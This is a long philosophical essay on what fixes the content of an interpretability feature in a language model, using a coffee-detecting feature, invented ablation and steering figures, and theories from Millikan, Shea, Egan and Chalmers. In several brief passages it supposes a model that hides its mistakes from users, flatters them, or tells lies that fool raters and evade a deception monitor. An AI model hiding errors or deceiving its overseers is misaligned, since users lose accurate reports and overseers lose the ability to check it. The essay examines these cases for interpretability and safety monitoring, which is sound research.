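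Ruth Millikan determines a state's content by looking at what the part of the system that uses it needs. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so the state means "food". Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the state. The function of the frog's visual cells is to respond to size, darkness and movement, so the state is about those properties. She argues that this fits how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision. David Papineau, like Millikan, looks at a state's effects, but he derives the content of a belief from the desires it helps to satisfy. A frog probably has no desire for flies as distinct from food, and he accepts that the content of such a simple state may be indeterminate.

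Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle which of these answers is right, because flies, food and small dark things went together in the frog's past. Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* rules out some candidates. Suppose a toy lets only its smallest balls drop through a set of holes, and those balls all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but for their size, since colour makes no difference to which balls drop. The distinction doesn't help much with the frog, because two properties of flies help explain why frogs have the state. Being small and dark affected whether the state came on, and being food affected whether the frog survived.

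The same indeterminacy applies to F. Suppose the letters "coff" activate F, and later layers use it to predict words such as "barista" and "espresso". By Neander's rule, F represents the letters, so its firing on "coffin" is correct. By Millikan's rule, F represents coffee, because those predictions tend to succeed only when the passage is about coffee. Its firing on "coffin" is then an error.

### Shea's task functions

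In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea ties content to the tasks a system performs. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system reaches it across a range of inputs and conditions. One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions, and Yetman repeats it in *Representation in large language models* (2025). The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. The squirrel's route might be stable because earlier visits to the feeder got it food.

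A state then represents the condition whose correlation or structural correspondence with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. If the squirrel succeeds because one of its states correlates with the feeder's position, the state represents that position. This account combines the causal, structural and historical ideas, and gives a reason to ignore most of a state's correlations.

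Yetman objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map. He therefore requires only that the state enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented. The objection works for maps, which get their content from the people who drew them, but it is weaker for F, because nobody gave F a content before the model began to use it. If we drop success from the theory, we need another way to choose between coffee and coffins, and Yetman doesn't try to say how content is determined.

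For a language model, the obvious task function is predicting the next token. The model does this on a huge range of texts, and feedback during training stabilised the ability. We can therefore ask which of F's correlations explains the model's successful predictions.

### Whether gradient descent selects

Everything so far assumes that training can give a feature a function. The standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight *w* in the network after every batch of passages:

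Δw = −η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w

Here B is the number of passages in the batch, Lᵢ is the loss on passage *i*, and η is the learning rate, a small number. The derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, so a weight grows when a slightly larger value would have lowered the average loss.

Suppose the letters "coff" excite F through a certain weight, and a training batch contains nine passages about coffee and one about a coffin. If the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.02 on each coffee passage and +0.01 on the coffin passage, the average is −0.017, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight grows by 0.0017. Training has strengthened the connection because doing so improves the predictions about coffee, even though it makes the prediction about the coffin slightly worse. F's firing on coffins is therefore a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product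 of pumping blood.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes training as a long series of tiny adjustments, which must produce each new response without destroying the others. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that this process meets the teleosemantic requirement for selection. They have a good case, because the connections that make F fire are there partly because they helped with earlier predictions.

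The analogy with evolution is loose, though. Natural selection needs a varied population in which the more successful members leave more copies of themselves. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights that doesn't reproduce, and it calculates each change instead of trying variants and keeping the best. An animal's learning from feedback is a better comparison, and Shea already counts such learning as a stabilising process. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction" by carrying information, so reproduction isn't essential on their view either.

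A more serious difficulty is that training changes weights, and in a network with superposition a single weight can contribute to many features. A weight may therefore have grown because of what it did for features other than F. Shea (2021) locates a deep network's representations in patterns of activity across a whole layer, because training gave the network its task at that level, and he sets aside the activity of individual nodes.

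If F is a latent, the autoencoder's training also shaped it, without ever changing the model's predictions. At best, the model's training selected a direction and the latent copies it. So when a gap comes from the autoencoder, as when the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the model hasn't failed to do what its training selected it to do.

### What F's firings are worth

A researcher can estimate how much F contributes by ablation, which means removing its activity and measuring the change in the loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. For example, a rise of 0.05 nats corresponds to a fall in the correct token's probability from 0.20 to about 0.19. The ablation results below are invented and exclude F's 20 firings on other topics.

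| Topic | Firings | Change in loss per firing without F | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 180 | +0.05 | +9.0 |
| Tea and other hot drinks | 90 | +0.01 | +0.9 |
| Coffins | 10 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

Without F, the model gets worse at predicting passages about coffee and slightly better at predicting passages about coffins. If F had the same effects during training, it persisted despite firing on coffins, so those firings look like errors. Extending the label from "coffee" to "coffee or coffins" raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.731, but it lowers the total benefit from 9.0 nats to 8.9. F responds to half the coffin passages, but this no longer counts in favour of including them, because those responses don't improve the model's predictions.

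It is still unclear whether F's content includes tea. If the content is the class with the largest total benefit, it is "hot drinks", at 9.9 nats, but by that rule any class on which F helps even slightly would become part of the content. If we use the average benefit per firing instead, "coffee" scores higher, at 0.05 compared with about 0.037 for "hot drinks", but a narrower class such as espresso could then score higher than coffee, as with Usher's ratio. Teleosemantics has no rule for how large a benefit must be to belong to the function.

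Looking at where the benefit on tea comes from does help. Suppose 15 of the 90 passages go on to mention coffee, and F saves 0.06 nats on each of those and nothing on the other 75. The total is still 0.9, but F helps on tea only when coffee is mentioned later, which supports "coffee". If the saving is spread evenly over all 90 passages, "hot drinks" becomes more plausible. We can't use ablation to learn about the 210 passages on tea and other hot drinks where F was inactive, since there was no activity to remove.

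The figures also don't settle the frog dispute. On Millikan's view, the harm done by the firings on coffins is a sign that the state gave false information to the layers that use it. On Neander's view, F may have detected the letters "coff" as it should, and the harm comes from what later layers did next.

#### Present use and past selection

Ablation measures what F does now, but F's function depends on what it did during training, which may be different. Noses are useful for holding up glasses, but that isn't why people have them. Similarly, a feature might help with a kind of text that the model never saw in training, or it might have been useful early in training and do almost nothing in the finished model. Present usefulness is therefore only evidence of past selection.

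The evidence also depends on the sample. In the imagined funeral magazine, F fires on roughly 18 passages about coffee, 9 about other hot drinks and 500 about coffins. With the same effect per firing, removing F changes the total loss by 0.90 + 0.09 − 5.00, or −4.01 nats, so the model would predict the magazine better without F. Teleosemantics, unlike precision, gives us a reason to prefer one sample over the other, because only the mixture of texts in training could have shaped F.

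Training also leaves better records than evolution. In plain gradient descent, every update is an average over passages, so the total change in a weight is a sum of contributions from individual passages. A researcher with the training data and enough saved copies of the model could estimate how much of a connection's growth came from passages about coffee. This estimate would be more direct evidence than ablation, though it would be less exact for most models because their developers use training methods that also depend on earlier gradients. It still wouldn't distinguish coffee from the letters "coff", since most of the English passages that contributed would contain both.

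Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on their view, the features of a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random weights happen to equal those of a trained one, would represent nothing. The features would fire on the same texts as the trained model's, and ablating them would have the same effects. But they would not represent anything, because no selection has made some of the model's outputs successes and others failures. A short period of training could begin to supply the missing functions.

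An engineer may well find this hard to accept, because a monitor would work equally well on both models. In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea answers a similar objection by asking why we attribute content at all. He considers three reasons and argues that two support a role for history and the third is compatible with it. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but if a label is only meant to predict firing on new inputs, the history matters only as evidence about the mechanism.

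### Coffee or writing about coffee

Even if training gave F a function, that function might concern text and not the drink. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a defender of world-directed content has to show that the model has functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing those things helps it perform them. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't obviously provide such functions. Goldstein and Levinstein believe that language models represent the world, but they concede that this stage puts no direct pressure on them to do so.

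As Williams argued with the example of capital cities, this doesn't mean that pre-trained models represent only text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, but the frog's state is about flies or food, not descendants. Similarly, a model could keep track of coffee to predict text.

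The frog, however, benefits by eating an actual fly, whereas F lowers the loss by helping to predict words. If all the coffee in the world vanished and the training texts stayed the same, F would be exactly as useful in training as before. Coffee therefore contributes to F's selection only through what people have written. This doesn't show that F represents only text, since the texts have the patterns they do partly because coffee exists.

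#### The case for content about the world

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that what a system can represent depends on its task. A pure language model performs only linguistic tasks, so it can't represent concrete objects, but a chatbot may have tasks that concern the world and could therefore represent the things those tasks involve.

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further in the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have learned about it from others, and a language model is another link in this chain of communication.

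For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Their main example comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rank the model's answers by norms such as helpfulness and truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers the second model rates highly. If an internal state survives because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on what the world is like. On this view, a fine-tuned model that makes a false statement about coffee has failed at one of its functions.

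They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Other research found directions that encode whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When researchers used such a direction to change a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

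This is strong evidence that training a model to predict text can produce states that track something the text never describes, and that the model uses those states. But Othello is a favourable case because the rules and the list of moves together determine the board position, so information about one is information about the other. A text about coffee does not determine the facts about coffee in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce world-directed content only in limited domains.

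Finally, they suggest that a prompt can give a model functions. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, then asked it for the codes of new words. Success depended on the actual colours, so the examples may have given the model a world-directed function that lasted only as long as the prompt.

#### The challenge from the same theory

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses teleosemantics to argue instead that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, the patterns of which words appear together. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects those features towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of a model's answers.

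The point about beliefs is a serious problem for the argument from fine-tuning. Suppose most raters believe that coffee stunts children's growth. A model that agrees gets a high rating, and one that correctly disagrees gets a low one. Matching the raters' beliefs is rewarded whether or not they are right, while matching the facts is rewarded only when they are. If a state's content depends on what made it successful, the state more plausibly represents what raters believe than what is true.

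Cojocariu (2026) raises a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape danger. Cojocariu argues that it is no longer convincing for systems that training selects for acceptable language, because their connection to the world comes from the people who rate them.

I think the challenge succeeds against the general claim that fine-tuning for truthfulness gives a model content about the world, but its force depends on where the feedback comes from. A rater who checks each answer against a reliable source ties the reward more closely to the facts than one who goes by opinion. If the reward comes from running a program to test whether it works, the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the program. Such training would support the view that the code-error feature is about errors rather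 than what programmers say about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post gives the example of recent robot models, whose training selects internal states that help them choose successful actions.

The post also raises the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts, since its training rewards very different things from those that shaped ours. F's function might be to indicate that words about coffee are likely to come soon. F would then represent neither quite the drink nor the letters "coff", which would explain why it helps on a few passages about tea.

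Firing records and ablation can't settle the dispute between the two papers. In a variation on their Swamp LLM, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned one. If the ICML paper is right, a feature could represent word statistics in one model and human beliefs in the other, although no experiment on the finished networks would find any difference.

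This may not matter much for a coffee monitor. The ICML paper denies that competence about the world always requires content about the world, at least for understanding. Deception is a harder case, because a safety monitor is most useful for catching lies that would fool raters. If fine-tuning selected a feature for matching what raters recognise as deceptive, the feature could fail to activate on such a lie and still be correct by the standard it was selected for.

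## Deciding by intention and interpretation

Perhaps what people want from a system can determine what its features represent. If a safety team's deception monitor missed a lie, the team would call that a mistake, even if training had selected the underlying feature only to match the lies that raters recognise. Some philosophers instead think investigators choose a feature's content when they describe the system. Others think content depends on the best interpretation of the whole system and its surroundings.

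### Berkeley's line and its user

George Berkeley, who mocked Locke's abstract idea of a triangle, thought that a particular idea becomes general when someone uses it to stand for all other ideas of the same sort. He gave the example of a geometer who shows how to cut a line in half by drawing a black line an inch long. The geometer uses the drawing to stand for every line, whatever its length or colour, so the lesson applies to all of them.

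Berkeley also explained why the geometer is justified in doing this. If a proof about triangles uses a drawing with a right angle and two equal sides, but no step relies on either property, the same steps work for any other triangle.

Berkeley's proposal answers the question of breadth better than resemblance could. Like the picture of Socrates, a drawing of a triangle resembles members of several classes, but its user can make it stand for isosceles triangles, all triangles or polygons, depending on what she wants to prove. But to do this, she must already be able to think about triangles as distinct from polygons. The proposal therefore explains the drawing's generality by the generality of her thought, which still needs an explanation.

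In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, Robert Cummins objects to the idea that mental states get their content from a user's intentions. He traces to Berkeley the tradition that a representation means whatever its user intends it to stand for. In the best-developed modern version, which follows Paul Grice, a speaker's intentions fix what she means by a word on one occasion, and a shared convention gives the word its lasting meaning. For mental states to get their content this way, someone would have to use them intentionally. But people don't intentionally use the early stages of their own visual processing, and aren't even aware of them, so the user would have to be some part of the mind with its own beliefs and intentions. Cummins sees no reason to believe in such inner agents, and adds that ordinary intentions are themselves mysterious.

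One possible repair is to replace the inner agent's intentions with something simpler, such as the goals and plans that some computer programs store. Cummins doubts that these could serve the same purpose as intentions. If "water" refers to H₂O and not to the lookalike liquid XYZ, the intention behind the word must also be about H₂O, and it is unclear how a program's stored goals could be that specific.

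The objection applies to F if we look for its user inside the network. Later layers multiply F's activation by their weights, but they don't intend it to stand for coffee.

### Purposes from outside the network

Unlike a mind, a language model is an artefact, and people outside it have intentions about it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) uses these intentions to explain content. It keeps the teleosemantic idea that a state represents whatever condition it has the function of carrying information about, but replaces functions from training history with "deployment functions". The account has four steps:

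1. A system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict the next token.
2. A component has the function of doing something if it contributes to the system's function by doing it.
3. If the component contributes by carrying information about some condition, it represents that condition.
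4. If it fails to carry that information, it fails to make its contribution, and so it misrepresents.

The second step is controversial because nobody designs the features of a neural network. No engineer put F into the model for a purpose, the way a watchmaker fits a spring to drive the hands. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions that come from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

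*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern researchers found that some minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. The paper concludes that forming the plates is a function of the minerals, whatever the Romans believed about them.

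The example gives good reason to think that people can give a function to a part they know nothing about, but it helps less in deciding what a part represents. Forming plates is one physical effect, which a microscope can reveal. As in the disagreement about the frog, "indicating coffee" and "indicating the letters 'coff'" can describe the same firings of F, and both could be how F helps the system.

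The account handles error better. In 1975, Cummins introduced a weaker notion of function, which covers whatever a part contributes to some ability of the whole, whether or not anyone wants that ability. Under that notion, a part that stops contributing has a different role. A deployment function sets a standard because people expect something of the system, so a part that stops contributing is malfunctioning. But a part acquires the function only by making the contribution, so the account needs to allow for parts that usually contribute but sometimes fail, and how often they may fail remains open.

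### One set of weights and two businesses

Suppose a café uses one copy of the model that contains F to answer questions about its menu, and a funeral director uses an identical copy to find records of coffins in an archive. The invented figures below show how many of 1,000 requests each copy handles correctly with and without F.

| | Café assistant | Funeral archive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with F | 940 | 910 |
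| Correct answers without F | 900 | 880 |
| What F indicates when it helps | Coffee | Coffins |
| F fires on a passage about coffee | Correct | Error |
| F fires on a passage about coffins | Error | Correct |

F contributes to each business by indicating something different, so it represents coffee in the café and coffins in the archive. If the café sold its copy of the network to the funeral director, what F represents would change even though every number in the network stayed the same.

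The same feature could represent different things in different uses, just as the same kind of knot in a handkerchief can remind one person to post a letter and another to buy milk. A feature's label would then be incomplete without a description of the use, and websites such as Neuronpedia would need to list the uses too. Listing them would be harder for general-purpose chatbots, since one user may ask for a recipe while another writes an obituary. The definition counts anyone who uses the system, so F could have several contents at once.

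The figures also don't show that F's content differs between the two businesses. F might help both by indicating the same thing, the letters "coff", while the instructions in each prompt lead later layers to use that information differently. The owners' purposes can't settle this, because neither owner has any view about letters. Their purposes also don't determine how broad the content is. The café's owner wants correct answers about tea as well as coffee, so a feature for "coffee" would help, and so would one for "hot drinks".

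F might not help the archive at all. In the earlier ablation example, the model predicted passages about coffins slightly better without F. If its answers about coffins also improved without F, F would have no function in the archive, and so no content there, even though it fires on about half the coffin passages.

#### What the purposes leave out

Basing content on deployment functions avoids one consequence of basing it on training. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the features of Swamp LLM represent nothing because it was never trained. If a company found that model and used it to answer questions, its features would immediately acquire deployment functions, which fits how engineers would treat the model.

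*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives a similar reason for preferring its account. Researchers look for representations in order to predict failures and to build models that serve people better, and they judge success by what people now use a model for, which may differ from what training rewarded. Much interpretability research does work this way, but safety researchers also look for processes that serve nobody's purpose. Suppose a model has learned to hide its mistakes from users, and one of its features tracks whether a user is likely to notice them. The feature contributes to nothing that anyone designed or wanted the model to do, so by the second step it has no deployment function for this role. The account therefore gives no reason to think that the feature represents whether the user is likely to notice. On a theory based on training, it could still represent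 this if hiding mistakes had earned higher ratings.

A defender could accept both training and use as sources of function and choose whichever suits the question. That would cover the hidden process, but a feature could then have a different content from each source, and its label would have to specify which one it describes.

### Content as the investigator's gloss

Frances Egan doubts that there is any fact for these theories to describe. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument before answering it. According to Egan, a complete computational theory of an ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and which things in the world reliably go with which internal states under normal conditions. Together these explain why the system usually succeeds at its task and why it sometimes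 fails.

Egan calls content a "gloss" on the theory, which connects the mathematics with what readers already care about. Suppose activity in a brain area correlates with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. A scientist who studies face recognition will say the area represents faces, because this makes the point of the research clear. On Egan's view, no scientific principle rules out the other two descriptions.

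Egan holds that content would belong to the theory itself only if scientists distinguished internal states partly by their content, and only if that content was determined by a natural relation rather than by the scientists' purposes. She thinks neither condition holds. Scientists identify an edge detector in the visual system by the function it computes from patterns of brightness. It could compute the same function in an environment where its activity correlated with something other than edges. Its content would then change even though the mechanism worked the same way.

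The theory of F would consist of the formula for its activation, its effects on later layers, and its firing rate on each topic. An engineer could use these to predict F's behaviour without a label. "Coffee" might be a helpful gloss for a café owner, and "words that start with 'coff'" for someone who studies spelling. The disjunction problem would disappear, because no further fact would make one label right and the other wrong. Which firings count as errors would depend on the gloss. A gloss would still have to name something that correlates with F's activity, which rules out "chess".

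Heemskerk accepts Egan's two requirements but argues that some neuroscience meets them. Heemskerk suggests that a change counts as a change to "the system itself" if it affects what the system does in exercising some ability, or how it does it. If changing a state's content would have such an effect, the content helps explain the ability. The main example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. Heemskerk argues that the study distinguishes neural states by their contents, and that those contents are constrained by what the brain itself can tell apart and decode, not determined by the readers' interests. The argument concerns particular studies, so content could still be a gloss in others.

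We can try a similar test on F. Suppose "coffee" and "hot drinks" are both candidate labels, and F fires on a passage about an unnamed drink. Later layers might use F's activity to infer that the drink comes from beans if F represents coffee, but only that it could burn someone's tongue if F represents hot drinks. Researchers can check which inference depends on F. If two labels imply no such difference, as with "cow" and "cow stage", which one to use would remain a matter of choice.

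Egan could reply that what later layers do with F is already part of her theory, and that the word "coffee" adds nothing to it. This seems right if researchers have a complete account of those layers. They seldom do, and a label that lets them correctly predict many separate effects of F is arguably more than a convenience. But they would need evidence of this for each feature, and a study of face recognition can't provide it for language models.

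The dispute matters for a deception monitor, which has to work in situations nobody has studied. If the label "deception" is only a gloss, it summarises past observations and gives no reason to expect the feature to behave the same way in new situations.

### Interpreting the whole system

The remaining approach starts with the whole system and assigns content to its parts afterwards. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a problem David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a stricter version a year earlier, in which the interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour.

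Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI. The interpreter knows a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as the relevant facts about its environment. From these, the interpreter has to work out the network's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. One guiding principle is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. To avoid assuming that AI systems have minds, Chalmers extends the idea to "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can then represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

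#### From a concept to a thought

On this approach, even a perfect label for a feature would give only a small part of an interpretation. Chalmers points out that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be represented as a goal, a belief or a supposition. If F represents coffee and fires in the café's model, the model might represent that the customer wants coffee, that the café has run out of it, or that coffee would go well with the cake.

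To tell these apart, researchers need to find out how a network combines concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on models that read short descriptions of a small world. One probe picks out names such as "Greg", another picks out countries such as "Italy", and a third detects which name belongs with which country. From these, the researchers can read off that Greg lives in Italy. The method covers only a few kinds of fact, but it shows how concepts are combined, which a label for a single feature leaves out.

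Some interpretable features may not represent a concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature might indicate a tendency in the model's behaviour without representing it. A feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone might likewise be part of how the model deceives, without representing deception. It could still be useful for a monitor, but the label "deception" would describe what the model is doing rather than what the feature represents.

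#### Errors in the whole and in its parts

An interpreter of the whole system can apply the earlier test and check what F's firing on a passage about a coffin leads the model to predict or say. If the model answers every question about the funeral correctly, we have no reason to think it has mistaken the coffin for coffee, whatever F is doing.

The correct answers don't determine whether F made an error that later layers corrected or correctly detected the letters "coff". Chalmers says theories based on how a system uses its states often leave such cases indeterminate. Theories based on what information a state carries work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Many philosophers now combine the two kinds of theory, and he thinks neither is complete on its own.

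#### What the surroundings contribute

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think that understanding an AI system takes more than examining its internal workings. As externalists, they think content depends partly on a system's relations to its surroundings and history. They argue that philosophers can apply externalist theories to AI if they first remove the assumptions that fit only humans. In one of their examples, a program leads a bank to reject a mortgage application from a woman called Lucie. Whether the program's output is about her credit risk depends on more than the calculations that produced it.

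Externalism implies that a model's weights and activations alone don't determine what a feature represents. Suppose that coffee, like water, had a lookalike on a distant planet that people there also called "coffee". If a model there learned from texts identical to ours, it would have a feature identical to F. On an externalist view, that feature could represent their drink while F represents ours.

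Chalmers suggests several ways for researchers to deal with this. They can include facts about the environment in their interpretation, or restrict themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. If they don't know the relevant facts, they can use a description that works in either environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. "The dark, bitter drink that people order in cafés" would fit both F and its counterpart, and using it would make predictions of the model's behavior only slightly less accurate.

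Narrower content, which depends only on the model and its text, is the same on two planets with identical texts, but it doesn't settle how broad a feature's concept is. "The dark, bitter drink" and "whatever people call by a word that starts with 'coff'" both depend only on the model and its text. An interpreter still has to choose between them by asking which makes better sense of the model as a whole.

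### Experience as the source of content

Other philosophers think that content comes from experience, not from interpretation or relations to the environment. On theories of phenomenal intentionality, what an experience is like for the person who has it fixes what it is about, whatever caused it. A disembodied brain with the same experiences as an ordinary person would therefore have the same contents. Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, objects that these theories don't explain how experience comes to represent properties and objects in the world. When Jane rests her hand on a mossy boulder, something must make her experience represent the boulder and not the waterfall behind it. Defenders of these theories can't appeal to causes or evolutionary functions, because they hold that the experience's own nature is enough. Ott argues that the only relation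 left is resemblance, which he thinks is worth defending, although he admits that critics may take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. If content does require experience, F has content only if the model has experiences or F gets its content from people who do. Even if the model had experiences, we would still need to know what makes an experience about coffee in general and not about a single cup.

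## Testing the label by intervention and on new inputs

Whatever fixes a feature's content, a label is more useful if it also predicts what happens when researchers interfere with the feature or give the model unfamiliar text. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, builds this into a definition. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

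1. Coactivation: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common sums without it. These conditions match two ways people use concepts. The concept of a metro lets someone group the Munich and London systems, and the concept of addition lets a child solve sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees, so Freiesleben expects most representation in models to be approximate.

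Freiesleben's condition that a feature should be active when its concept is present is too easy to meet by itself, because a feature that is always active meets it for every concept. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labelled as being about climate change that fires on almost 97% of tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests the converse, that the concept should be present when the feature is active, and calls this specificity. A good label needs to meet both Freiesleben's condition, which concerns recall, and specificity, which concerns precision.

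Even with this addition, the conditions don't determine how broad a label should be. F is active for coffee and, less reliably, for hot drinks, and removing it could change what the model predicts about both. To choose between the labels "coffee" and "hot drinks", researchers need interventions that should have different results depending on which label is correct.

### What each test licenses

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
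|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Predicts the concept from the model's internal activity | The information is present |
| Ablation | Removes the feature's activity | The output depends on the feature for these inputs |
| Patching | Replaces the feature's activity with its value on another input | The difference between the two values affects the output |
| Steering | Sets the activity to a chosen value | The feature can push the output in some direction |
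| New domains | Repeats the tests on other kinds of text | The earlier results were not peculiar to one dataset |

Running the tests roughly in this order makes sense because decoding takes little compute and there is little point in steering a feature that carries no information about the concept. But the next test is still necessary after a positive result on the one before it.

Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models similarly encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

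Ablation can show that a feature is causally relevant to a model's output, but it doesn't by itself establish the feature's causal role. Suppose that removing a feature F makes "espresso" less likely in a passage about a café. F might detect coffee, or it might track informal writing, where "espresso" is common. To tell these apart, a researcher has to say what operation F performs, then predict which outputs should change when F changes and which should stay the same. If F detects coffee, removing it should also change the model's predictions in a formal report on coffee exports, but not in a chatty post about football.

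Patching lets a researcher compare two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, they could run the model on "She ordered a cup of tea", replace F's activity with its value from "She ordered a cup of coffee", and check whether the model gives a higher probability to words about espresso. Unlike strong steering, patching uses a value that F reaches in normal operation.

Adding information to a model's activations and removing it are different tests. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran both on GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. This difference averages about 3.3, and a difference of that size means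 the correct name is about 27 times as likely as the repeated one.

To test whether an autoencoder's latents are sufficient for the task, they replaced the activity of a group of components with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

Sufficiency = average difference with the reconstruction / average difference in the unaltered model

If the average fell from 3.3 to 2.8, for instance, the score would be 0.85. To test whether the latents are necessary, they removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activity and what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If the model still chose the right name, it would be relying on information the latents didn't capture.

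They also edited the names inside the model. Edits made with some autoencoders trained on sentences of this kind worked about as well as edits along directions computed from labelled examples. This is encouraging for latents, although the comparison required knowing which properties of a sentence matter. Other researchers had already identified those properties for this task, but nobody has for most of what a language model does.

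### What F should do under each reading

The table gives the main predictions for F. "Suppress" covers both removing F's activity and pushing it lower still.

| Intervention | Coffee | Hot drinks | Coffee or coffins | The letters "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise F after "My favourite drink is" | "Coffee" rises | "Coffee", "tea" and "cocoa" rise | "Coffee" rises | "Coffee" rises |
| Raise F after the same words in Russian | The Russian for "coffee" rises | The Russian for all three rises | The Russian for "coffee" rises | No change |
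| Suppress F before "espresso" | "Espresso" falls | "Espresso" falls | "Espresso" falls | No change |
| Suppress F before "tea" | No change | "Tea" falls | No change | No change |
| Suppress F before "coffin" | No change | No change | "Coffin" and "casket" fall | "Coffin" falls and "casket" rises |

The first test resembles the usual demonstration of steering, but it is the least informative because "coffee" should become more likely under all four readings. A researcher who looked only at that word could easily become confident in the wrong label.

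The last test separates the two readings that involve coffins, but only if the researcher also checks the probability of "casket". Suppose the model gives "coffin" a probability of 0.60, "casket" 0.25 and all other words together 0.15 before the intervention. Suppressing F divides the weight of every word F supports by ten, and the model then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

| Next word | Before | If F supports the letters "coff" | If F supports coffins |
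|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffin" | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| "Casket" | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Other words | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

If F supports a string of letters, "coffin" becomes less likely and the probability of "casket" more than doubles, because the model still represents the idea of a coffin and uses another word for it. If F supports the idea, both words become less likely.

In the invented ablation results, the model predicted passages about coffins slightly better without F. This counts against the label "coffee or coffins" and against the view that F helps the model write words starting with "coff". But F could still detect those letters in the text, with later layers using them as a sign of coffee.

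For each of these tests, a researcher should measure probabilities over many prompts, including unrelated ones, rather than rely on single completions, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Otherwise, a general disturbance to the model could be mistaken for an effect of F.

### Steering experiments

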